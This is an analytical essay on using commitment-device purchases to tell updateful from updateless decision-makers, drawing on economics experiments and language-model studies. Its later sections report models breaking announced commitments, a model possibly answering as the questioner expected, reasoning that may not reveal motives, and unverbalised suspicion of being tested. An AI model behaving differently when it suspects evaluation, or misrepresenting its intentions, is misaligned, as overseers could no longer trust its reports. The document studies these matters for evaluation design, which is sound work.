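An agent that meets all three of Meacham's conditions may still want a commitment device because of how others will respond to seeing it. According to *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), a functional decision theory agent facing an accurate predictor considers its decision process as transparent as a public commitment. But if the other party can't predict the agent, the agent's intentions aren't transparent.

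Suppose a second driver cannot read people and gives lifts only to travellers who show him a bank order. An updateless traveller will die without one, however firmly she intends to pay, so she values the order at $999,000, and so does a CDT traveller. The tester can separate the wish to convince the driver from the wish to control one's own later choice by comparing what a traveller would pay for an order the driver sees with what she would pay for a secret one.

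| Offer | CDT or EDT traveller | Updateless traveller |
|---|---|---|
| Secret order, driver reads people with 99% accuracy | $979,010 | Nothing |
| Visible order, same driver | $989,000 | $9,990 |
| Secret order, driver trusts only paper | Nothing | Nothing |
| Visible order, same driver | $999,000 | $999,000 |

The table assumes that the first driver takes anyone who shows him an order. An updateless traveller would therefore pay up to $999,000 − $989,010 = $9,990 for an order she can show him, because it removes the 1% chance that he will mistake her for a liar. The CDT traveller would likewise bid $9,990 more for a visible order than for a secret one. Subtracting $9,990 from each traveller's bid for the visible order leaves what she would pay to change her own behaviour, which is $979,010 for the CDT traveller and nothing for the updateless one.

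A secret order is informative only if the driver's forecast reflects the order's effect on the traveller. If he judges her by her honest expectation that she will pay, the order changes that expectation, and he notices the change without seeing the order. But if he relies on what he knew about her last year, the order comes too late to affect his forecast.

Economists who study self-control define commitment in a way that excludes strategic motives. In *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, Laibson (2015) counts a restriction on an agent's choices as commitment only if it brings no outside benefits, such as a tax advantage or a stronger position within the household. A locked savings account that also keeps money away from a spouse would not count.

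#### How visible does a device have to be?

A tester might be able to remove the strategic motive by making the device slightly hard to see. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what the second player observes eliminates the advantage of moving first.

Suppose a firm could keep a rival out of its market by building a large factory, but a small one would be more profitable if the rival stayed out anyway. The rival learns the factory's size from a report that is occasionally wrong. If the rival is certain that the firm has built a large factory, it will dismiss a report of a small one as an error and stay out. But then the firm would do better to build the small factory, so the rival can't reasonably be certain that it built the large one.

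Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, show that this result depends on considering only equilibria in which neither player randomises. If players can randomise, Bagwell's game always has an equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation when the noise is small. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* tested four versions of a similar game, each with a different signal quality, and found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players. A device that others observe imperfectly can therefore keep most of its strategic value, so the tester needs one that others cannot observe at all.

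Some commitments have value only because others can verify them. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, imagine a pill that makes people forget chosen information and leaves a sign that they took it. A buyer wants to inspect a secret before he pays for it, but the seller fears that he will keep the information without paying. If he visibly takes a pill that erases the secret unless he buys it, the seller can safely show it to him. Schlegel and Sun argue that language models could do something similar, using separate instances of a model running on secure hardware. If the seller can't tell how a buyer would otherwise behave, an updateless buyer has as much use for such a device as anyone else, so buying one isn't evidence about his decision rule.

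### Temptations the agent would resist

An agent may also pay to remove an option that it is sure it wouldn't take. *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) describes a woman who in the morning prefers a vegetarian lunch but will crave a hamburger at noon. She can choose a vegetarian restaurant, or go to one that serves both dishes and resist the hamburger. Resisting it takes effort, so she may prefer the vegetarian restaurant even though she would eat the same meal in either place.

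In their model, she values a menu A at

U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y)

where u(x) is the value of option x when there is nothing to tempt her, and v(x) is how tempting x is. She chooses the option with the highest sum of u and v. The cost of self-control is the difference in v between the most tempting option on the menu and the one she chooses.

Suppose that u is 10 for the vegetarian dish and 4 for the hamburger, and that v is 0 for the dish and 5 for the hamburger. A menu with only the dish is worth 10 to her, and a menu with only the hamburger is worth 4. If the menu has both, she chooses the dish, since 10 + 0 is more than 4 + 5, but temptation lowers the menu's value to 10 − 5 = 5. She would therefore pay up to 5 units of utility to take the hamburger off the menu. If v were 8 for the hamburger, she would choose it, since 4 + 8 is more than 10, and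 the full menu would be worth 12 − 8 = 4, the same as the hamburger alone.

The woman who resists is not dynamically inconsistent because, as Gul and Pesendorfer stress, her preferences do not change between morning and lunchtime. An updateless traveller could be in a similar position if she would certainly pay the driver but would find it painful to hand over $1,000 while free to walk away. She might pay $300 for a bank order to avoid that pain.

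A tester can offer this traveller the order again in the car, once the driver has agreed to take her. She will still want it because the struggle is still ahead of her, whereas a CDT or EDT traveller will not, because the order would now only cost her $1,000. The tester can also collect bids for the order and draw lots to decide which bidders receive one, then see whether those who reach town without it pay. Bidders who expected to refuse and do refuse were guarding against a change in their choice, while those who expected to pay and do pay had some other motive.

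#### A story nobody read

In *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, Toussaert (2018) applied this method in a laboratory. Participants did a tedious task for money and were tempted to give up some of their earnings to read a sensational personal story by somebody else in the room. Before the task, they ranked three options: no access to the story, a free choice whether to read it, and receiving it for certain. They also predicted whether they would read it if given the choice. Toussaert then used a random procedure to implement their preferences, so some of those who wanted no access were given the choice anyway.

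Someone who expects to give in is indifferent between having the choice and receiving the story for certain. Only 2.5% of participants wanted no access and had this indifference, the pattern that standard models of dynamic inconsistency predict. Between 23% and 36%, depending on how strictly Toussaert classified them, ranked no access first, having the choice second, and receiving the story for certain last. Nearly all of these people predicted that they would resist. When they had the choice, only one of them read the story, compared with more than 20% of the other participants.

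The ranking alone does not show that they disliked the effort of resisting, because someone who expected to give in half the time and feel no temptation the rest of the time would rank the three arrangements in the same order. The forecasts make that explanation unlikely. Participants as a whole also performed worse on the task when they could read the story, which Toussaert treats as only suggestive evidence that resisting it took effort.

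A purchase in this experiment was therefore poor evidence that the buyer foresaw a change of mind. It is uncertain how common the motive is elsewhere, because curiosity about a stranger's story is a mild temptation that people may find unusually easy to resist. Gul and Pesendorfer's model assumes that only the most tempting option matters, so it can't represent someone who finds ten desserts together harder to resist than any one of them.

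### Why an updateful agent may refuse

The motives described so far lead agents to buy commitments even when their decision rule has no fault to correct. Updateful agents, in turn, have other reasons not to buy, even when they foresee that they will later act against their present wishes.

#### The value of flexibility

A person who is unsure what she will want tomorrow has a reason to keep her options open. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) shows that someone who never prefers part of a menu to the whole menu can be treated as uncertain about her future tastes. A commitment device removes options, so its buyer has to weigh the lost flexibility against the bad choices the device prevents.

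Laibson calculates how often the loss is larger. A woman has to do a one-hour task that takes between $0 and $40 worth of effort, depending on the day, with every amount equally likely. Each day of delay costs her $5. She is present-biased (β = 0.7) and knows it. If she commits to a first-day deadline, the effort costs her $20 on average. If she doesn't commit, she waits for a day when the effort costs less than about $14.70, and her total cost, including the delays, averages about $16. She therefore refuses the deadline even if it is free.

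Her present bias does little harm here. Someone without it would do the task on any day when the effort cost less than $20, and would spend $15 on average, so even a perfect contract would save her only about $1. Laibson concludes that present bias creates demand for commitment only in special cases. Charging a few dollars for commitment removes most of that demand.

The stakes in predictor problems are usually much larger, but flexibility can matter there too. Before Omega tosses its coin, a CDT agent values a contract to hand over $100 on tails at $4,950. Suppose there is a 1% chance that, when Omega asks for the money, the agent will need its last $100 for life-saving medicine, and that it values its life at $1,000,000. The contract now has an expected cost of 0.5 × 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $5,000, so the agent refuses it. A contract that lapses in a medical emergency would still be worth about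 $4,900, if Omega's prediction allows for the emergency. The tester can offer both contracts to find out whether the agent objects to being updateless about the coin or only to giving up money it needs to survive.

Partial restrictions are often the best compromise. In *Commitment Vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) study a person who expects both temptations and useful news about her needs. Under certain conditions, she does best by committing to a minimum level of saving, which leaves her free to save more.

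Another approach is to charge people for flexibility. In a second group of 118 people, Cofone reduced both vouchers by $1 for anyone who waited for more information. Seventeen people (14.4%) waited anyway, compared with the 10% of the other group who paid for the private voucher immediately. This difference could be due to chance. Cofone relies more on a much larger difference between the 61% of participants who waited when choosing early cost $1 and the 22% who waited when neither option had a charge. This is less clear evidence of a preference for flexibility than it seems, because someone with no preference about timing would also wait to save a dollar. In an earlier experiment, Casari and Dragone (2015) recorded people's plans and followed them over several dates. They found widespread reversals and demand for flexibility, and neither exponential nor hyperbolic discounting could explain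 the behaviour.

An agent may also expect to think of possibilities it has not yet considered. Macé and colleagues point out that the earlier an agent commits, the less time it has had to think, and the more likely it is to later discover something that would have changed its plan. This gives the agent a reason to delay under any of the four rules.

#### Distrust of the device

A contract is worth less to an agent that thinks it may not work. If a CDT agent assigns probability r to the contract with Omega binding it, it values the contract at r × $4,950, which is $495 when r is 10%. Distrust therefore lowers a bid but doesn't reduce it to zero, unless the agent also fears that the device will do harm, for example that the seller of a bank order might empty the traveller's account.

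The tester can ask a third party to hold the fee and return it if the contract fails to bind the agent. The agent then pays only if the contract works, so it should bid up to $4,950 however much it doubts that the contract will work, as long as r is above zero.

Artificial agents have their own reasons to doubt that a commitment device will work. The secure hardware that Schlegel and Sun have in mind lets outsiders verify which program is running and keeps the program's data private. But researchers have extracted secrets from such hardware by observing its timing and memory access patterns. An agent that knew this could reasonably pay little for an assurance that the hardware had deleted something.

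#### Doubt about the predictor

The contract for the transparent boxes is valuable only if the predictor can predict. If she is right with probability a, a CDT or EDT agent values the contract at

$1,999,000 × a − $1,000,000

which is $979,010 at 99% and $199,400 at 60%. Below about 50.03%, the contract is worth less than nothing, and an updateful agent will refuse it.

An agent therefore turns down a cheap contract only if it is almost completely sceptical of the predictor. If it thinks there is only a 10% chance that the predictor is as good as advertised, and otherwise expects her to do no better than a coin toss, it estimates her accuracy at 54.9%, and the contract is still worth $97,451. But an agent that regards the problem as fiction might well be completely sceptical. An updateless agent that believed the predictor was guessing would also take both boxes, so a refusal under these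 conditions is not evidence for either rule.

Before making the offer, the tester can let the agent watch the predictor forecast other agents' choices and then ask it to bet on her next forecast. The odds it accepts give the value of *a* to use in the formula. The tester should also ask what the agent expects to do without the contract, because a naive agent refuses it for another reason, as the comparison of plans with acts showed.

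### How far a purchase should change the tester's mind

The strength of the evidence depends on how often each type of agent would buy. In an illustrative example with invented figures, a tester thinks an agent is equally likely to be updateful or updateless. The problem is counterfactual mugging, and the contract is offered before Omega makes its prediction, so agents following CDT, EDT and TDT all have a reason to buy. The tester estimates that only 60% of updateful agents would buy, since others value flexibility or doubt Omega, and that 20% of updateless agents would buy for one of the rival motives.

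If updateful agents buy the commitment 60% of the time and updateless agents buy it 20% of the time, then by Bayes' rule a purchase multiplies the odds that the agent is updateful by 60% / 20% = 3. Even odds become 3 to 1, so the probability that the agent is updateful rises from 50% to 75%. If better controls cut the updateless rate to 2% and leave the updateful rate at 60%, the ratio is 30 and the probability rises to 30/31, or about 97%.

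A refusal is weaker evidence than a purchase. With the original rates, 40% of updateful agents and 80% of updateless agents refuse, so a refusal lowers the odds that the agent is updateful to 1 to 2, or a probability of 33%. Cutting the updateless purchase rate to 2% hardly changes this, because 40% of updateful agents still refuse. To make a refusal much more informative, the tester has to remove updateful agents' reasons for refusing.

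| Updateful agents who buy | Updateless agents who buy | Probability of updateful after a purchase | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 75% | 33% |
| 60% | 2% | 97% | 29% |
| 95% | 2% | 98% | 5% |

The starting odds matter too. If only one agent in ten is updateful, a purchase at the original rates raises the probability that the buyer is updateful to just 25%. With the better controls, it rises to 77%.

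Some controls lower the purchase rates of both updateful and updateless agents, since updateful agents can also buy because they fear slips or dislike temptation. A purchase is still strong evidence that an agent is updateful if the updateless rate falls much further. For example, if 50% of updateful agents and 2% of updateless agents buy, a purchase raises the probability that the agent is updateful from 50% to 96%.

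#### Repeating the offer

Making the same offer several times may not strengthen the evidence. Suppose the 20% of updateless agents who buy are those who accept whatever a tester suggests, and would therefore accept the same offer five times. If the 60% of updateful agents who buy are equally steady, five purchases distinguish the two groups no better than one, and the probability that the agent is updateful stays at 75%. A tester who treated the purchases as independent pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 3, would wrongly put the odds at 3⁵ = 243 to 1, a probability of 99.6%.

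Usually only part of the confound carries over from one offer to the next. Suppose that 10% of updateless agents always buy, while each of the others buys by mistake one time in nine, independently at each offer. The overall rate is still 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 20%. Repeating the offer gradually screens out the agents who buy by mistake but not the habitual buyers, so no number of repetitions can raise the ratio above 60% / 10% = 6, or the probability above about 86%.

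After two purchases, the tester can rule out habitual buying, which more purchases of the same kind can't do, by waiting until the coin has landed tails and offering the same contract again. No updateful agent wants the contract at that point, but a habitual buyer accepts it. If the agent refuses, the only remaining alternative is an updateless agent that made two separate mistakes and then avoided a third. The probability that the agent is updateful then rises from about 84% to about 98%.

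## Testing language models

Language models are convenient subjects for a commitment test because a tester can make the same offer to the same model thousands of times, each in a separate call. So far, however, researchers have mostly asked models questions about decision theory and have not tried to sell them commitment devices.

### DTBench

The largest body of evidence comes from DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark), a set of 537 multiple-choice questions from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The questions concern situations where an agent's choice gives evidence about a prediction or about what copies of the agent will do. Caspar Oesterheld, who helped devise the Adversarial Offer, wrote most of them. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) divides the set into 407 capability questions and 130 attitude questions.

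Capability questions, such as what CDT would recommend in a given case, have right answers, while attitude questions, such as whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem, do not. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, random guessing would get 40% of the capability questions right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gets 98% right, missing about eight questions.

In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues reported that models with higher capability scores tended to agree more with EDT on the attitude questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports the same link among Anthropic's recent models. Capability scores and agreement with EDT also both rose when a model did more computation before answering. The correlation between the two is 0.97 across Anthropic's models, about 0.55 across OpenAI's and about 0.8 across all developers.

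Nobody knows why more capable models tend to favor EDT more. Among flagship Anthropic models, attitude scores track release date as closely as they track capability, so anything that changed steadily between releases could be responsible. Later models may, for example, have trained on more text from LessWrong, where one-boxing is popular. Or all models may lean equally toward EDT, with the more capable ones applying it more reliably. But in an analysis that grouped questions by scenario, overall capability still helped predict a model's attitude after controlling for how well the model understood the scenario, so reliability can't be the whole explanation.

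An EDT-leaning answer on DTBench is weak evidence about whether a model updates, because EDT and the updateless rules agree on most of the questions, as they do in the ordinary Newcomb problem. Only a few questions, including versions of Parfit's hitchhiker and counterfactual mugging, separate them. The benchmark's makers acknowledge this and tentatively plan to measure updatelessness separately, which mostly means writing more questions on which the rules disagree.

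Emery Cooper, who checked the capability questions, reviewed the attitude questions on which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, did not fully agree with EDT. On 13 of them, EDT and the updateless rules give the same answer, so the model did not fully agree with either. Ordinary EDT and the updateless rules give different answers on only 2. One more question was unclear, and another mentioned EDT by name.

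Cooper set aside another 16 questions whose answers may reflect something besides decision theory. In one, an AI assistant notices that a program will make an agent behave more like a causal decision theorist, and the question is whether the assistant must warn its user. Opus 4.7 answered no all four times. DTBench counts that as the CDT answer, but someone who rejects CDT could also think a warning unnecessary.

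#### Evidence from written reasoning

Anthropic also read what Mythos 5 wrote while answering the attitude questions. In 102 transcripts, the model worked out what functional decision theory (FDT) or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of these, it concluded that FDT agreed with EDT, and it always gave their shared answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT instead, and it gave that answer in 10. Anthropic suggests that the trend may really be toward FDT, which usually matches EDT on this benchmark.

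That is a reasonable interpretation of the whole pattern. But Mythos did not conclude in any of the 102 transcripts that functional decision theory disagreed with both EDT and CDT, as an updateless rule does in counterfactual mugging. The transcripts therefore don't show whether the model would hand over $100 after the coin landed tails.

Mythos rejected EDT's answer to XOR blackmail, among other questions. Yudkowsky and Soares use this problem to argue against EDT. An agent may face a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A perfect predictor sends a letter demanding $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. Once the letter arrives, an EDT agent pays, because paying is evidence that there is no scandal. CDT and functional decision theory agents refuse, because paying doesn't prevent a scandal.

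XOR blackmail would be a good problem in which to offer a commitment device. Suppose the chance of a scandal is 1%. An agent that would refuse to pay the blackmailer loses 0.01 × $150 million = $1.5 million on average. An agent that would pay loses the same $1.5 million and also pays $100 million whenever there is no scandal, for an average loss of $100.5 million. Before the predictor decides whether to write, an EDT agent would therefore pay up to $99 million for a contract that stopped it from paying the blackmailer. CDT and updateless agents would pay nothing for the contract, since they refuse anyway. In Newcomb's problem, only the CDT agent buys a commitment device, so the two offers together would distinguish all three kinds of agent.

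Mythos's refusal is weaker evidence of its decision theory than it seems. In its reasoning, the model identified the problem's source paper, noted that the paper recommends refusing, and wrote that the expected answer was no. It may have given the answer it thought the questioner wanted.

### The sleep-mask question

One DTBench capability question is about whether to buy a commitment device. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) gives a shortened version, in which Alice is about to face the transparent boxes, with a predictor called Newcomb's Demon. Should she buy and wear a sleep mask? The model can answer yes, no or not enough information.

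The mask works like the blindfold that an EDT agent would pay for. It is worth up to $979,000 to Alice if she follows EDT and the Demon is right 99% of the time and foresees the mask, but nothing if she follows CDT or is updateless. The right answer therefore depends on which decision theory Alice follows, the price, and whether the Demon took masks into account.

A model that answers correctly shows that it can work out what Alice would buy under a given rule. It may not follow that rule itself, just as a committed two-boxer can teach EDT and grade answers to the mask question accurately. The model also spends nothing on the mask and will never face the boxes.

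Capability still matters to a test of demand, because an agent will pay to prevent a later choice only if it foresees that choice. A weak model that leans toward EDT might fail to predict that it would take both boxes. It would then turn down the mask and look updateless, as a naive traveller does when she declines the bank order. Fable 5's score of 98% makes this mistake less likely, provided the model can predict itself as well as it can predict Alice.

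### Stated preferences and how they move

When researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol which decision theory is correct, each chose functional decision theory 100 times out of 100. This theory is closely related to TDT and usually takes an updateless form. If the models act on it, neither would gain much from a commitment device.

Fable's answers were less consistent in a separate trial of Newcomb's problem. It took both boxes under the default prompt, but only one when instructed to ignore the consensus among philosophers and think about its own position. Functional decision theory recommends taking one box in either case. More academic philosophers favour two boxes than one, so Fable's two-box answer probably came partly from deference to them.

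An informal trial in early 2026 shows how hard such answers are to interpret. Models from seven developers all took one box in the standard problem. The questioner then cut the prize in box B from $1,000,000 to $1,001, and only the models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI switched to two boxes. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box is worth $990.99 on average and taking both is worth $1,010.01, so EDT, TDT and updateless agents should all switch. One box is better only if the predictor is right more than about 99.95% of the time. A model that stays with one box may be assuming a nearly perfect predictor, or it may have learned that one box is the sophisticated answer.

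#### Training on games against copies

Training can change a model's stated decision theory too. Researchers trained Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. If both copies cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both defect, each gets nothing. If only one defects, it gets 2 points and the other loses 1. An EDT agent cooperates because its copy will probably do the same, while a CDT agent defects because its choice can't affect its copy's.

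The training procedure ran each prompt 16 times, scored each answer by its average result against the other 15, and reinforced the answers that scored above the group's average. If eight of the 16 answers cooperate, each cooperator meets seven cooperators and eight defectors, and averages (7 − 8)/15, or about −0.07 points. Each defector meets eight cooperators and seven defectors, and averages 16/15, or about 1.07. The procedure therefore reinforces defection, even though 16 cooperators would each score 1 and 16 defectors would each score 0.

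After 70 steps of this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 of its answers moved from EDT's side to CDT's, and only 2 moved the other way. The researchers had designed the training to make the effect easy to observe, so the size of the shift doesn't indicate how large an effect ordinary training has. But the shift means that a model's decision theory may not be fixed. An updateless model that expected such training before its next choice would have a good reason to buy a one-boxing contract now.

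Kimi's answers still depended on the wording of the question after the training. In 18 of 20 samples, it answered that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, up from none before. But in another 20 samples, it never answered that LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that game, although most people there favour cooperating.

#### Choices in games

A model's choices in a game are somewhat better evidence of its decision theory than its opinions about theories, even if only imaginary points are at stake. Kundu and colleagues told nine models how similar another player's decision-making was to theirs, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and then had them play a single prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the cooperator got nothing.

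Suppose the other player matches the model's choice with probability b and otherwise defects. Cooperating is then worth 2b and defecting is worth 1, so an EDT agent cooperates when b is above 50%. Six of the nine models behaved roughly this way, defecting at 0% similarity and reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, as a CDT agent would. Claude Haiku 4.5 fitted neither rule, since it cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity and not at all at 100%.

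Kundu and colleagues also included something like a placebo offer. In some runs they told the models that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses, which carry no information about how the players decide. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated at high scores, so at least part of their response was to the word "similar". The game also could not have detected updatelessness, because the players observe nothing before they choose.

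### Plans, beliefs and acts

Comparing a traveller's plans with its actions distinguishes a naive traveller from an updateless one. This comparison is harder to interpret for a language model, which may fail to act on its beliefs or plans for reasons unrelated to its decision rule.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied the small model gpt-oss-20b as it moved through a grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They estimated the model's beliefs about its situation from its internal activity, and its values from the moves it made. They then calculated how much value each move lost compared with the best move according to those beliefs. The average loss was 0.467 when the model had to move immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned in writing.

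Part of this gap may be measurement error. Even after the model reasoned, the estimated values predicted only 45% of its new moves, against 25% for guessing among four directions. Some individual failures are harder to explain this way. In three of them, the model chose to walk into a wall, even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the wall blocked the way.

The timing of the decisions suggests that a model's written reasoning may not reveal its motives. The preferred move typically settled about halfway through the text. When the text announced a choice, the preference had usually settled hundreds of tokens (short pieces of text) earlier. A model could likewise decide to buy a contract before writing its explanation for buying it.

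*When Agents Lie* (2026) records how often models broke their announced commitments over ten rounds of various games. In a public goods game, in which players decide whether to contribute to a shared pot, a GPT model broke 97% of its commitments in the first round and 5% in the last. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, a Llama model broke about 98% throughout. These rates don't measure dynamic inconsistency, because a model may announce one thing while intending another. To measure it, a tester should ask for the model's plan privately, where the model has nothing to gain by misleading another player.

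#### Forgotten plans and repeated answers

A model can also abandon a plan because it has lost its record of the plan. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) tested an agent that kept its goals in an external store while it played interactive games. The agent never abandoned its plan when it had the store, but did so at essentially every opportunity without it. Only two of the runs without the store gave a usable measurement, however. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines agents that promise to do things their set-up gives them no means of doing. A tester could mistake either of these practical failures for a change of mind.

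Keeping the plan and the act in one conversation creates the opposite problem. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) found that the earlier answers of 22 models influenced their later ones. For example, a model's answer about whether chess is a sport can affect its later answer about whether chess is mainly a hobby. Similarly, a model that has written that it will pay may then pay because of that sentence, and so look resolute or updateless.

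The tester can check whether the model is following the text of the record by editing the plan in it. If the model pays when the record contains a plan to pay and refuses when it contains a plan to refuse, it is following the text. An updateless model with the same earlier beliefs should pay either way.

Standard questionnaires have these difficulties too. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) measured preferences with 15 instruments and compared them with play in three games about shared resources. The measured preferences did not consistently predict play. A model of behaviour fitted to one game helped predict choices in the others, which suggests that testers should estimate a language model's preferences from choices similar to the one of interest.

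The answers a test allows also affect its results. According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), models' stated values match their later forced choices much better if the models can say beforehand that they have no preference between two values. If they can also decline to choose in the later cases, many consistently decline, and the agreement almost disappears. A tester who offers a model a contract and records only yes or no could therefore mistake indifference for a wish to buy.

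### Time preferences

Present bias can make even an updateless agent buy a contract, so a tester needs to know whether models are impatient. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) report that models discount the future three to eight times less steeply than people do. They use a hyperbolic discount rate k, so a sum A due in D days is worth A/(1 + kD) now. At the human rate of about 0.013, $100 due in 30 days is worth about $72 now. The models' rates were below 0.005, at which the same $100 is worth at least $87.

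A low discount rate k doesn't rule out preference reversals, since hyperbolic discounting can produce them whenever k is positive. The rates also changed when models reasoned step by step, which increased present bias in a 4-billion-parameter model but made an 8-billion-parameter model unusually patient.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) had models choose between smaller, sooner sums and larger, later ones, and fitted the probability of waiting as a function of the delay and the premium for waiting. For most models, that probability did not change with delay and premium in the consistent way that discounting requires.

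Rios-Sialer and colleagues also gave models a deadline and a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. When the deadline was between one and five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time. The small model they studied most closely still chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended largely on the order of the options. Several frontier models chose correctly at least 95% of the time.

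Training a model for a different purpose can also shift its time preferences. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four models to be more cautious with money and other resources. All four also became more inclined toward immediate rewards. A tester should therefore measure time preferences in the exact version of the model that will receive the offer.

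A more basic difficulty with these measurements is that a person who chooses a payment in a month has to wait for it, while a model that reads "in a month" finishes its answer without waiting. Its choices may reflect what people write about patience and reveal little about how it would treat its own later work. Putting the fee and every later cost at the same point in the task, as with payments on a single date, removes most of the problem.

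### What a test of demand would need

No published experiment appears to offer a language model a commitment device at a price and record whether the model buys it. The nearest work adapts the marshmallow test, in which a child can have one treat now or two after a wait. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) has a model choose at each step between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) analyses how long models wait, and mentions economists' work on commitment and on naive and sophisticated agents. Either experiment would test self-control if the model could pay a fee to remove the smaller reward. Testing the model's decision rule would also require a predictor of its choices.

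#### A real cost

A model gives up nothing when it spends imaginary dollars. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, avoided this problem by making 20 models perform the tasks they chose. In one experiment, models chose between a job and a version twice as long. Some jobs were tedious, such as converting numbers to Roman numerals, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. Models chose the shorter version more often when the job was tedious, and this tendency was stronger in more capable models. A tester could therefore require tedious work in exchange for a commitment device, after confirming that the model being tested avoids such work.

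Parfit's hitchhiker can easily be restated with chores. Suppose a model's second call is due to convert 200 numbers. A predictor cancels the job if she forecasts that the second call, after learning of the cancellation, will agree to convert 20 numbers for her. The 200 have already been cancelled when the second call decides, so a CDT or EDT model that dislikes the work refuses to do the 20, while a TDT or updateless model does them.

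In the first call, the tester offers the model a device that makes the second call do the 20 conversions, in exchange for 5 conversions done immediately. If the model predicts that it would otherwise refuse in the second call, and the predictor is perfect, it expects 200 conversions without the device and 20 with it. It should therefore accept a fee of up to 180 conversions. If the predictor spots only 80% of refusals but can see the device, the model should still accept a fee of up to 160 − 20 = 140. A model that expects to do the 20 anyway should not accept any fee. TDT and updateless models would both do the 20 and turn down the device, so telling them apart would require a version of counterfactual mugging.

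#### A device that binds another call

The software that runs the model calls has to enforce the commitment device, for example by removing the option to refuse from the second call. If the model only writes a promise in the first call, it can ignore that promise in the second.

In the first call, the model must also give weight to what happens in the second. A model that gives no weight to work in another call has no reason to accept the device under any decision rule. The tester can check this without a predictor by offering to remove 50 conversions from the second call if the model does 5 in the first. If the model declines, its refusal of the commitment device is not evidence about its decision theory. The tester also needs to pass a record of the first call to the second, or truthfully tell the model in the first call how the two are connected.

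#### A predictor that isn't a rehearsal

The simplest way to forecast the second call is to run it beforehand. But then the model in the second call can't tell whether it is in the forecast run or the real one. Suppose it assigns probability s to being in the forecast run and gives equal weight to work in either run. Agreeing saves 200 conversions if it is in the forecast run and adds 20 if it isn't, so even a CDT model agrees when 200s is greater than 20(1 − s), which is when s is above 1/11, or about 9%.

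A CDT model that foresaw this would not need the device, and the tester would probably mistake it for an updateless one. A safer method would be to base the forecasts on the model's behaviour in earlier, differently worded problems, and to tell the model that they are made this way. The forecasts would be less accurate, but the device would keep most of its value, as the calculation with 80% accuracy shows.

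#### Unfamiliar wording and suspicion of a test

Mythos 5 recognised XOR blackmail from the paper that introduced it, so a test that uses boxes, demons or hitchhikers partly measures what a model has read. A dispute over conversion jobs is less likely to make the model recall a published answer. Afterwards, the tester can use a separate call to ask whether the problem resembles a known one and to check whether the model can calculate the payoffs correctly.

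A model may also choose differently because it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic reports significant rates of this awareness in Mythos 5 and says the model does not always put it into words, so asking the model is not enough. A tester with access to the model's internal activity can use a probe, which is a simple classifier that detects a concept in that activity. The tester can then compare purchases in runs with and without signs of suspicion. If the model buys only in runs with those signs, its purchases are poor evidence about its decision rule.

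Testers should also do what they tell the model they will do. Wang and colleagues cut off some of the longer tasks after 300 tokens to save money, without the models knowing. This probably didn't harm their experiment, but later models may read about it and stop believing that they will have to finish the work. Kundu and colleagues give a similar warning about their made-up similarity scores.

#### Using copies

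With a language model, unlike with a person, the tester can copy the conversation just before the offer and continue each copy differently. He asks some copies what they expect to do, offers the device to others, and offers a third group a placebo that binds the second call to refuse. The rest go on to the second call with no offer. The copies can't affect one another, so asking some about their plans can't create a plan in those that receive an offer. The tester should vary the order of the options, because Wang and colleagues found that several models strongly favoured whichever option was in a particular position.

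The copies that receive no offer also show how consistently the model chooses. Suppose they agree to the 20 conversions 60% of the time and refuse the other 40%, and the predictor foresees each choice correctly. The model can then expect 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 200 = 92 conversions without the device and 20 with it. An updateless model that predicts this inconsistency would pay up to 72 conversions to be bound, for the same reason as a traveller who fears a lapse. Only a bid well above 72 would suggest that the model expects its decision rule to recommend refusing.
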